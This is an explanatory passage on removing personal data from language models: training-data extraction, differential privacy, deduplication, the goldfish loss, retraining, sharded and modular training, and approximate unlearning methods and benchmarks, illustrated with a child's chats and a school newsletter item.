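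No published extraction test appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is a side check in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), for which researchers had OpenAI models, including GPT-6-sol, write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The overlap in wording gave no sign that the models reproduced the originals, even those from 2019 that were probably in their training data. But the researchers weren't trying to extract text, so the check is weak evidence of what a determined user could obtain.

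Results from older models may not hold for newer ones. Chen and colleagues found that larger models within a family memorize a larger share, but that OLMo 3 memorized a smaller share than OLMo 2 at the same sizes. They attribute this difference to OLMo 3's larger training set.

### Deleting a record and deleting a fact

If a test extracts the newsletter item, and the company deletes it from the training data and retrains the model from scratch, the new model may still complete the item word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on a large scale in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

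Researchers trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and found between 76,648 and 175,813 cases, depending on the model's size, in which it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

When researchers deleted only exact copies of the sequences from the training data, the new models still completed up to about 40 percent of them. That share fell to about 1 percent when they deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences.

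The model could still complete some sequences after filtering, for two reasons. The researchers searched the original training data for a sample of these sequences and found near-duplicates of each one that differed just enough to escape the filter. Other sequences, such as a list that counts in Roman numerals, were so predictable that a model could complete them without having seen a copy. As the filter became stricter, the sequences that could still be completed shifted from memorable text, such as famous quotations, toward predictable patterns.

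Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object to using this result as evidence that extraction is an unreliable sign of memorization. They argue that if the training data contained a near-duplicate of a text, then for all practical purposes it contained the text. Liu and colleagues themselves found no case in which a model had creatively composed a deleted text. The two groups disagree mostly about what counts as a member of the training set. Under either definition, deleting only exact copies is not enough.

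Liu and colleagues also tested whether models can still learn a text when the remaining copies are badly damaged. They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 altered versions of a text of about 1,000 characters. Even when random tokens replaced half of each version, the smallest model learned to reproduce the original, which it had never received intact. The setup was artificial, but quotations and faulty transcriptions damage texts in similar ways.

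The newsletter item could survive in the same way. If one of the three websites corrected a typo or shortened a sentence, an exact search for the school's version would miss that copy. A filter that matches any run of five tokens would find it but also delete much unrelated text, because a 300-token item contains 296 such runs and many will be ordinary phrases. A sensible approach would be to search for passages that share much of the item's wording and have a person check the doubtful ones.

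Such a search still deletes only particular texts, and a fact they contain can remain in others. If the blog post by the classmate's family gives the child's swimming time, a retrained model could fail every 50-token extraction test on the newsletter and still state the time correctly. A retrained model may also reproduce text from the deleted item without revealing anything about the child, for example if every item in the newsletter opens with the same greeting and the model learned it from other issues.

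A model can also infer facts that no training text contains. Makhlouf and colleagues gave ten models invented conversations and asked for the writers' characteristics. On average, the models' first answer gave the correct gender 86.8 percent of the time and came within five years of the correct age 38.9 percent of the time. If someone pastes the child's messages into a chatbot, the chatbot may estimate the child's age even if the company never trained it on anything about the child.

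A company that retrains for the parent should therefore put the near-copies and any retellings it can find into the forget set. It should then prompt the new model for details specific to the child, such as the swimming time or the street. If the model still produces one of them, the company has to find out whether another text supplied it, the prompt revealed it or the model guessed.

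## Limiting each person's influence during training

A developer that trains on the chats and the newsletter item can still limit how much the model retains of them. Differential privacy sets a limit that can be proved mathematically. Removing duplicates and leaving some tokens out of the loss take less computation, but only experiments show that they work. The developer has to decide to use any of these methods before training starts.

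### Differential privacy

Let D be a training set and D′ the same set without one record. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, adding or removing one record can make no outcome more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The inequality has the same form as the one for approximate unlearning, but it applies to the original training.

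An outcome can be anything people get from the finished model, including its answer to a question. Suppose δ is zero, which is called pure differential privacy, and ε is 2. Suppose a model trained without the newsletter item has a one-in-a-million chance of answering some prompt with the child's street. Since e² is about 7.4, a model trained with the item has at most a 7.4-in-a-million chance of doing so. The same factor limits what anyone can infer about the training data. A neighbor who starts at even odds that the item was in the training set can reach odds of at most 7.4 to 1, or a probability of about 88 percent, however they analyze the weights.

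The usual way to train with this guarantee is called DP-SGD. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out the steps. For each record in a batch, the training program computes a separate gradient g, which gives the change in the weights that this record alone would call for. If g is longer than a fixed limit C, the program clips it to length C:

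ĝ = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

The program then adds up the clipped gradients of the B records in the batch, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by B:

g̃ = (1/B) · (Σ ĝ + N(0, σ²C²I))

Here N stands for normally distributed noise and σ sets its strength. The weights move by −ηg̃, as in ordinary training.

With clipping, even an unusual record, such as the only text that mentions a certain street, can add no more than C to the sum. The noise then hides whether the record was there. Drawing batches at random also helps, because an attacker doesn't know which steps used the record.

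Clipping alone is not enough to stop a model from revealing personal details. In fine-tuning tests by Noor and colleagues, it cut the share of contact details that Llama 3.2 1B revealed after 10 repetitions from 64.4 percent to almost none, but after 50 repetitions the model revealed all of them even with clipping. Gemma 3 1B revealed 83.3 percent after 50 repetitions with clipping, compared with 61.7 percent without it.

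### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers one record, and the developer decides what a record is. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights and was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

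A person whose data fills several sequences gets a weaker guarantee. Under pure differential privacy, ε is multiplied by the number of sequences. Five sequences raise ε from 2 to 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the one-in-a-million chance of revealing the street could rise to about 2.2 percent. The neighbor, starting from even odds, could become nearly certain.

If δ is above zero, it grows as well. The standard formula for a group of k records multiplies δ by (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1), which gives the following bounds for VaultGemma.

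| Sequences with the person's data | ε | e^ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12 | 24 | 26 billion | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | 196 billion | more than 1 |

For 13 or more sequences, the formula gives an upper limit above 1, which is no guarantee because no probability can exceed 1. The newsletter item, at 300 tokens, would usually fit in one sequence. But Google included some documents in VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. The child's chats, at 20,000 tokens, would fill at least 20 sequences, too many for the formula to guarantee anything.

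These are worst-case figures. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) reports a tighter proof for DP-SGD, under which the guarantee weakens roughly in proportion to the number of examples instead of exponentially. The child may therefore be better protected than the table suggests, but Google gives no figure for a whole person.

### Protecting everything from one user

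User-level differential privacy treats all of a user's records as a single unit. The developer first caps the number of examples from each user. For each batch, the program can then pick users at random, average the gradients of each user's examples, clip that average and add noise. Ganesh and Charles compared this method with picking single examples and adding more noise. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on Stack Overflow posts and news articles. Picking users worked better in most cases, and both methods produced a better model than no fine-tuning.

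The cap matters because some people write far more than others. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had 2 messages and the busiest had 5,049. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on up to ten emails per sender and measured its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Perplexity was 19.5 without privacy protection, 28.5 with a user-level ε of 8 and 35.2 with an ε of 1.

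For the 40 chats, the natural unit would be the parent's account, which would protect the child's messages without anyone having to work out who typed them. But the training program would need a record of which chats came from the same account, so a company that unlinks chats from accounts before training would have to keep at least a random label for each account.

The newsletter item has no such unit. If the developer treated each website as a user, the item and its copies would belong to four users, and the blog post by the classmate's family would belong to a fifth. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists such connected texts as one reason it is hard to calculate how much privacy a language model really provides.

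### What private training costs and achieves

Google estimates that VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.24 percent, compared with 39.75 percent for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and 6 percent for the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2, from 2019.

Privacy may not explain the whole gap to Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 training recipe. Still, one would expect a model that can hardly learn from a single text to recall facts poorly. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a fact has to recur several times before such a model learns it, and that the model often states something false instead of leaving the fact out. For example, it might invent a street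 name if asked where the child lives.

Google ran the standard extraction test on about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data and found no memorization. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9 percent for the larger Gemma 2 2B. The two results are compatible because the privacy guarantee is weakest for repeated text.

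Private training can also protect data better than its formal bound guarantees. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models with an ε of 5 per example and recovered none of the planted contact details in 9,600 attempts. This held even for details repeated 50 times, for which the simple group formula gives no meaningful guarantee. A more persistent attacker might recover some. The models also became less capable. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.2 1B fell from 78.8 to 47.4 percent and Gemma 2 2B from 86.5 to 73.8 percent.

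The protection covers only the stage of training that uses it. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without it, the model revealed 45.8 percent of the details that occurred 50 times. A company that pretrained privately but fine-tuned normally would protect the newsletter item but not the chats. Google's more recent work includes private fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a complete workflow for it using Gemma models.

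### Removing duplicates

Repetition makes leaks more likely, so removing duplicates is a safeguard. At best, it could prevent nearly all leaks, as in the controlled test on Gemma 2 2B, where the model never leaked details planted only once. Removing duplicates also strengthens differential privacy, because each copy counts as a separate record.

In real datasets, a filter that looks for exact matches misses near-copies, as the retraining experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed. It also keeps different articles that each name the child, because they are not duplicates. Even a text that occurs once has some chance of being reproduced by the model, and removing duplicates sets no upper limit on that chance.

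### The goldfish loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the training loss:

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) · Σᵢ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Gᵢ is 0 for a token that the program skips and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. When it is later generating the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes the text that follows diverge from the original.

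The program must skip the same tokens every time a passage occurs, or the model will learn them from another copy. It therefore determines whether to skip a token by applying a fixed formula, called a hash, to the tokens just before it.

Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating them 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss, but none when the loss skipped a quarter of the tokens. The Apertus developers skipped only 2 percent. *Apertus* reports that they planted book passages in the training data up to 128 times, and that the models' continuations resembled the originals no more than they resembled unfamiliar books. By contrast, *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-weight model trained with the ordinary loss reproduced most such passages almost perfectly after 128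 exposures.

The method fails when copies differ slightly. Of 10,672 passages tested on Apertus, the model reproduced 22 largely intact, all from works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays that appear on the web in many versions. A different line break changes the hash, which moves the gaps, so the model can learn from one version what is left out of another.

The goldfish loss makes it unlikely that a model will recite the whole newsletter item, but it does little to hide short personal details such as the street name. If a program skips 2 percent of tokens at random, a five-token street name has about a 90 percent chance of containing no gap. If the child mentions the street in 20 chats, the words before it differ each time, so the gaps do too.

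The method also leaves most of a text's influence in place. In one membership inference test, Hans and colleagues could still identify more than 60 percent of the training articles while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand articles that weren't in the training data. They write that the method "comes with no guarantees."

### Whether private training makes deletion unnecessary

A company with a differentially private model could argue that it has nothing to remove. If training without the child's record would have been almost as likely to produce the same model, leaving the model unchanged meets the definition of approximate unlearning, with the same ε and δ. This argument is mathematically correct for a single record.

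Differential privacy is also useful evidence under laws that depend on what someone can extract from a model. An extraction test covers only the attacks the tester tried, while differential privacy also limits attacks nobody has invented yet. If the newsletter item filled one sequence and ε were small, the company would have a strong case that the weights reveal almost nothing that depends on that item. It could not say the same of the 40 chats without user-level protection. It also could not promise that the model hasn't learned a fact that many texts repeat. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of its model of that name, acknowledges this limit.

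The argument weakens as requests add up. If 10,000 people with one record each ask for removal, the forget set contains 10,000 records, and an ε of 2 per record gives no useful guarantee about removing them all. In the extreme case, everyone whose chats went into fine-tuning might withdraw. The retrained reference would have no fine-tuning on chats, while the company's model would still have learned from all of them.

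Limiting each person's influence also doesn't honor a refusal. Xu and colleagues make this point about removal requests that arrive after deployment, and it applies even more clearly to an opt-out made before training. A parent who switches off training is asking the company not to use the chats, and training on them with added noise still uses them. To honor the request, the company would have to leave the chats out of the training run and, if the parent also asked for erasure, delete the stored copies.

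## Exact removal by retraining and modular training

The parent wrote three months after training ended, too late for the company to leave the child's data out. The company can still remove the data exactly by retraining the model without it. Some designs achieve the same result by retraining or detaching only part of the model, but most of them work only if the company prepared for them before training.

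### What full retraining guarantees and costs

To retrain from scratch, the company deletes the forget set from its training data, starts from new random weights and runs the whole training procedure again. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes such a run as a certificate for the person who requested the deletion. Nobody has to work out what the old model learned from the child's data, because the new model was never trained on it. The guarantee covers only the records in the forget set, not any copy of the newsletter item that the company misses.

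A frontier model costs far more to train than the larger Olmo 3 model, which cost $2.75 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for the models it released. Poleg's tracker in *The price of the frontier* uses data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive single run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The research institute Epoch AI predicted in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate.

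Retraining a model is much cheaper than developing it. The $500 million was about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computation for research and development that year. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, which a company can largely skip when it repeats a known training process. However, the company would have to repeat its safety tests and could not use the processors for other work during retraining.

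Suppose one training run costs $300 million and 1,000 people ask for removal. Retraining separately for each person would cost $300 billion, while retraining once for all of them would cost $300 million, or $300,000 per person. If the company leaves their records out of a model it was going to train anyway, the only added cost is finding and filtering the records.

The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument, that retraining for each request is unaffordable, is therefore true but less important than it seems. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) calls retraining infeasible in most cases, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) says the same of models with billions of weights. This is right for retraining on demand, but developers regularly train new models for commercial reasons and can honor a person's request when they train the next one.

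### How long a person would wait

If the company finalizes the dataset for a new model every six months and releases the model three months later, a request takes three to nine months to have an effect. Only requests that arrive just before the dataset is final would meet even the longest legal limits, which are three months under the GDPR and 90 days in California. Waits may also grow, because training runs have been getting longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

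A new model also has to start from weights that the opted-out data did not influence, but developers can build several releases on the same pretrained weights. If the next release starts from the checkpoint saved before fine-tuning, the company can leave out the chats, but the newsletter item will still have influenced the weights. If it starts from the previous release, both the chats and the newsletter item will have influenced them.

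The old model can stay in use after its successor comes out. Business customers may have built products on it and want the company to keep running it, and other organizations may have downloaded the weights. For the removal to be complete, the company would have to retire the old model, delete its checkpoints and stop using it to generate training text. A model deletion order could force the company to do this, but a promise to leave the child out of the next model doesn't cover any of these steps.

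### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training, a way to retrain only part of a system.

1. The developer splits the training data at random into 20 equal parts, called shards, and puts each record in only one of them.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training. Each shard's data arrives in slices, and the training program saves a checkpoint before adding a new slice.
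3. When someone uses the system, all 20 models answer and a program combines their outputs. Image classifiers can vote on a label or average their probabilities. Language models could average their probabilities for each next token.
4. To delete a record, the developer finds its shard, returns to the last checkpoint from before the record's slice, and retrains that one model from there. The other 19 never received the record.

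Retraining one shard takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain all of them. Slicing speeds up retraining further, but by a factor of at most 1.5 on average for a randomly placed record, and the developer has to store all the checkpoints.

The savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. A given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 1 − 1/S, where S is the number of shards, and escapes K deletions with that probability to the power K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

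S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

The table gives the results for 20 shards, without slicing. It measures cost in full retraining runs.

| Deletions | Shards affected, on average | Cost if handled together | Cost if handled one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 0.99 | 5 |

With 20 shards, ten deletions affect about 8 shards, and 100 affect nearly all of them. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding no longer saved time beyond about three requests per shard. They thought this limit acceptable because research on removal requests to Google suggested that people ask to remove only one item in a million. But the savings depend on the number of requests per shard, not on their share of the dataset. In a set of a billion chats, one in a million is 1,000 requests, or an average of 50 per shard.

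The arithmetic also holds only if a deletion concerns one record. If the company assigned the child's 40 chats to shards at random, they would land in about 17 shards, and the family's request would take almost as much computation as full retraining. If it put all the chats from an account in the same shard, the request would affect only that shard. This requires the kind of account label that user-level differential privacy also needs.

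Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping data from the people most likely to ask for deletion into small shards. The company might do this with accounts that children appear to use, so that most requests would affect only a few models that take little compute to retrain. They warn that this grouping could make predictions less fair.

### Why splitting the data harms a language model

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast. Each shard had too few examples of each category, so accuracy fell by 19.45 points, even though they counted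 an answer as correct if the right label was among the system's top five.

A language model resembles the ImageNet case because it has to learn a vast number of facts that each appear in only a few texts. Suppose ten web pages mention the same fact. Random splitting spreads them over about eight of the 20 shards, so most of the models for those shards are trained on the fact once, and the other 12 are never trained on it. A single model trained on everything gets all ten mentions. Averaging the 20 models' probabilities cannot restore a fact that none of them has learned. If each model is as large as the original, every answer also takes 20 times as much computation.

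In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tested a related way of splitting the data. They trained models separately on general web text, mathematics, educational text and code, then averaged their output probabilities. The combination scored 43.4 on average across a set of benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for one model trained on all the data. The joint model had a different design and used about twice as much training computation, so splitting the data doesn't explain the whole gap.

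Using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but gives the developer more models to train and maintain, and *SoK* concludes that this trade-off limits the method as models grow. Lizzo and Heck consider the method rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training system and much more storage.

### Replaying a logged training run

A company can keep a single model and repeat only part of its training if it can return to a point before the child's data was used. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tests a system that records training precisely enough to repeat it. For each small batch, a log lists the records used, the random seed, the size of the training step and the batch's place in the sequence. The system also saves checkpoints at regular intervals.

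When a deletion request arrives, the developer removes the records from storage and restores the last checkpoint saved before training used any of them. The program then repeats the rest of the training from the log, replacing each deleted record with dummy text that does not contribute to the loss, so the other records keep their places.

The resulting weights are bit-for-bit identical to those of a run that followed the same training plan but left the deleted records' places blank. Conventional retraining would fill those places with other texts, which changes the batches, and it produced different weights on the smallest model tested. A parent who wants a child's records removed has little reason to prefer either method, since the records contribute nothing to the weights in both cases.

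In the largest test, the system deleted a random 5 percent of the records used to further train a model with 2.8 billion weights. All 2,775,208,960 stored values matched those from a separate comparison run. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug common to both could have gone unnoticed. The log took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

The replay saved almost no time, however. It took 52 minutes and the original run 53, because one of the deleted records had appeared near the very beginning. If m deleted records stand at random positions in a single pass through the data, the expected share of training to repeat is about

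m / (m + 1)

Replaying training from the first deleted record means repeating, on average, half the run for one record and 97.6 percent of it for 40 scattered chats. Placing one family's 40 chats next to each other would reduce this to about half, but requests from 100 such families would raise it to 99 percent. Replay saves much computation only when all the deleted records came late in training.

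Abdullah X ran every test on a single processor. Frontier training uses thousands, and they may add up numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The tests also covered only one request per run and did not include retiring old checkpoints. A company that trained its model without the log this method needs cannot use the method afterwards.

Exact removal may not visibly change what a model outputs. In another test, the system removed 400 of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors from the fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 1B. On the removed questions, the new model's preference for true over false answers was almost the same as before. Abdullah X draws no conclusion from this, because the model may have learned little about those authors from the original fine-tuning.

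### Modules that a developer can detach

Shi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities built FlexOlmo so that a dataset could be removed by switching off the module trained on it. FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of several modules. The team first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. They then trained seven more modules separately, each on 50 billion tokens from a different dataset, such as news, code or Reddit posts. They kept the public model's weights fixed while training these modules, so each module learned to work with the public model and, through it, with the other modules.

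The assembled model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token. To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its module and the matching entry in the router. The other modules were never trained on that data, so no retraining is necessary. When the team removed the news module, the model became worse at writing news but performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

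An optional last step slightly weakens this guarantee. It tunes the whole router on public texts that a classifier picked for their resemblance to the private datasets, so the router entries left after a removal still depend a little on the removed dataset. A strict developer would skip this step, which raised the average score only from 51.3 to 52.4, or repeat it after each removal.

Most of the overhead comes when people use the model. A version with three modules needed 2.5 times as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights, though it scored higher after equal training. In the four-dataset comparison, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A joint model trained with about the same amount of computation scored 46.3, and one trained with twice as much scored 51.5.

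Detaching a module that holds every user's chats would remove all of them, not just the child's. A separate module for the child would have only 20,000 tokens to learn from, compared with 50 billion for the modules in FlexOlmo. Detaching therefore suits a newspaper or hospital that withdraws a whole archive. For one family, the company could detach the chat module, retrain it without the 40 chats and put it back, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

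### Fine-tuning data and pretraining data

An ordinary language model's training is already divided in a similar way, into pretraining and fine-tuning. If the company still has the checkpoint from between the two stages, it can remove the chats exactly by repeating only the fine-tuning without them.

For the smaller Olmo 3 model, post-training used about 0.8 percent as many tokens as pretraining. If cost were proportional to tokens, repeating post-training for a $300 million model would cost about $2.3 million. A frontier developer probably spends a larger share, partly because of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training rewards the better ones. Denain and Wu assume that this uses processors less efficiently than pretraining. At ten times the share, a rerun would cost about $23 million and could handle every request made since the last one. A company that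 repeated post-training every two months and needed less than a month for training and tests could meet the GDPR's three-month limit for complex requests.

Smaller models take little time to retrain. Abdullah X's replay of the Llama fine-tuning had to start from the beginning and took less than half an hour on one processor. A school that fine-tunes a model of that size on pupils' essays could repeat the fine-tuning without a pupil's essays whenever the family objects.

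Isolating data also harms accuracy less at this stage, because all the parts share the same pretrained knowledge. Bourtoule and colleagues took an image model pretrained on ImageNet and split only its further training on a second dataset into shards. With ten shards, accuracy fell by about four points, or by less than one point when the correct label only had to be among the model's top five. Abdullah X lists several later systems for language models, including S3T, which trains small add-on components on separate parts of the data, and LMEraser, which divides private data among separately tuned prompts.

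The company can remove the 40 chats this way only if it has kept the earlier checkpoint, the rest of the fine-tuning data and a way to find the chats. The forget set should also include anything derived from them, such as a reply that a reviewer rewrote. If the company trained a separate model on the chats to score answers during reinforcement learning, it has to retrain that model too. If it has since built newer releases on the fine-tuned weights, it must go back to the checkpoint from before the chats and redo every later stage.

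None of this helps with the newsletter item, which entered during pretraining. Even if the company had logged the whole run and the item appeared only once, at a random position, replay would repeat half of the pretraining on average, or about $150 million of a $300 million run. If the company had trained on the page seven times, the expected share would be seven eighths. A company is unlikely to spend that much to remove 300 tokens. The parent would therefore have to wait for the next model the company pretrains from scratch, and the company would have to find every copy of the item before then.

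## Approximate unlearning and whether it removes the data

A company is unlikely to repeat half of its pretraining to remove a 300-token newsletter item, so it may try to adjust the finished weights instead. Approximate unlearning does this through brief further training. Most methods can stop a model from giving an unwanted answer to a direct question, but more demanding tests often recover the answer, which means the weights still held the information.

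### The common objective

According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, most methods look for new weights θ′ that make this sum small:

J(θ′) = λ₁ · L_forget(θ′) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ′) + γ · Ω(θ′, θ)

The forget loss falls as the model becomes less able to reproduce the forget set. The retain loss, usually the ordinary training loss on a sample of other text, rises if the model gets worse at that text. The last term is a penalty that grows as the new model's weights move away from the original weights θ. The developer chooses λ₁, λ₂ and γ, which set how much each term counts.

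In the child's case, the retain sample might include other school newsletters, so that the model can still write newsletters. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. Its forget loss is the log-probability that the model gives to the forget set, so each step makes those texts less likely:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

Here L is the ordinary training loss, computed only on the forget set. The minus sign of normal training has become a plus.

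The method has no natural stopping point, because a log-probability can fall without limit, whereas ordinary loss cannot fall below zero. The push also gets stronger as the text becomes less likely. A language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to its score is 1 − p. When the model gives the first token of the child's street a probability of 0.9, the push on its score is 0.1. Once the probability has dropped to 0.01, the push is 0.99. Training therefore pushes hardest on tokens that the model has already almost stopped producing, and it does so by changing weights that the model also uses for every other text.

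Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, ran gradient ascent without a retain loss on sets of books and news articles. The models scored zero on questions about both the texts they were meant to forget and the texts they were meant to keep.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the new model with the original one. If p(x; θ) is the probability that weights θ give to a text x, the forget loss is the average over the forget set of

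−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log [p(x; θ′) / p(x; θ)])

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) and β is a positive number that the developer picks. Let r be the ratio in the square brackets. Differentiating the formula shows that the push on a text is the push under gradient ascent multiplied by

2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

At the start, r is 1 and the two methods' updates are equally strong. With β at 1, the factor drops to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The updates shrink as the text becomes less likely, which makes the method more stable.

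NPO isn't stable enough to work alone. In tests by Di Gennaro and colleagues, NPO without a retain loss also scored zero on everything. With a retain loss, it kept nearly all of the model's other knowledge on the book dataset and about four fifths on the news dataset.

### Changing the internal representations

As a model reads a text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on these hidden states instead of the output. It uses two losses, which Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. One disturbs the hidden states that the forget set produces, typically by pulling them toward a random target. The other keeps the hidden states for ordinary text close to what they were. When a prompt mentions the child, later layers should then receive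 noise instead of information.

### What TOFU and MUSE measure

TOFU, one of the two benchmarks that dominate this research, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 per author (*Forget What Comes Next*, 2026). Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. For comparison, they can make a retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning another copy on only the remaining authors. The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models (*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, 2026). A high value means that the test found no significant difference between them. A second score measures how well the unlearned model still answers other questions.

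MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures whether the model can continue a text it was meant to forget word for word, whether it can answer questions about that text, and whether it still knows the texts it should keep. The table gives results from Di Gennaro and colleagues for all three measures. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a good method should come close to the retrained reference, not to zero.

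| Model | Books: wording | Books: facts | Books: other knowledge | News: wording | News: facts | News: other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 | 57.3 | 66.5 | 54.9 |
| Retrained reference | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 55.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0 | 23.3 | 67.7 | 6.3 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| RMU | 11.1 | 22.4 | 60.8 | 27.2 | 47.8 | 42.0 |
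| Margin self-correction | 0.9 | 30.9 | 65.3 | 1.1 | 19.4 | 23.1 |

Di Gennaro and colleagues propose margin self-correction, which compares each token of a text to be forgotten with the model's most likely alternatives. It lowers the probability of only those tokens that are still clearly more likely than the alternatives, and training stops when few enough of them are left. The resulting model came close to the retrained reference for facts and other knowledge on the books, but on the news articles it lost more than half of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

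Its TOFU results are similarly mixed. After forgetting 10 percent of the authors, the model's answers overlapped with the true ones about as little as the retrained model's did, and it scored higher than the retrained model on other questions. The run took 88 seconds on one processor, compared with 305 to 983 seconds for the other methods. But the model still gave the forgotten answers an average probability of about 0.33, more than twice the retrained model's 0.15. These scores may no longer be the best, since November papers such as *Forget What Comes Next* and *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) test newer methods on the same two benchmarks.

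The method also has a small mathematical guarantee. If at least a share 1 − α of a text's T tokens each have a probability of at most ρ, the probability of reproducing the whole text from its prompt is at most ρ to the power (1 − α)T, with the exponent rounded up. For the 300-token newsletter item, with ρ at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the bound is 0.5²⁷⁰, or practically zero. But 30 tokens can still have probabilities above 0.5, and the five tokens of a street name could be among them. Di Gennaro and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover reworded questions.

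### Invented authors, famous books and one real child

In TOFU, the developer knows exactly which 20 records concern each author, and no other text mentions that author. The model also learned about the authors in a brief final stage of training. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) avoided both benchmarks because unlearning may look more durable for newly inserted knowledge than for older knowledge. The 40 chats resemble TOFU in this respect, since they entered during fine-tuning, but the newsletter item does not.

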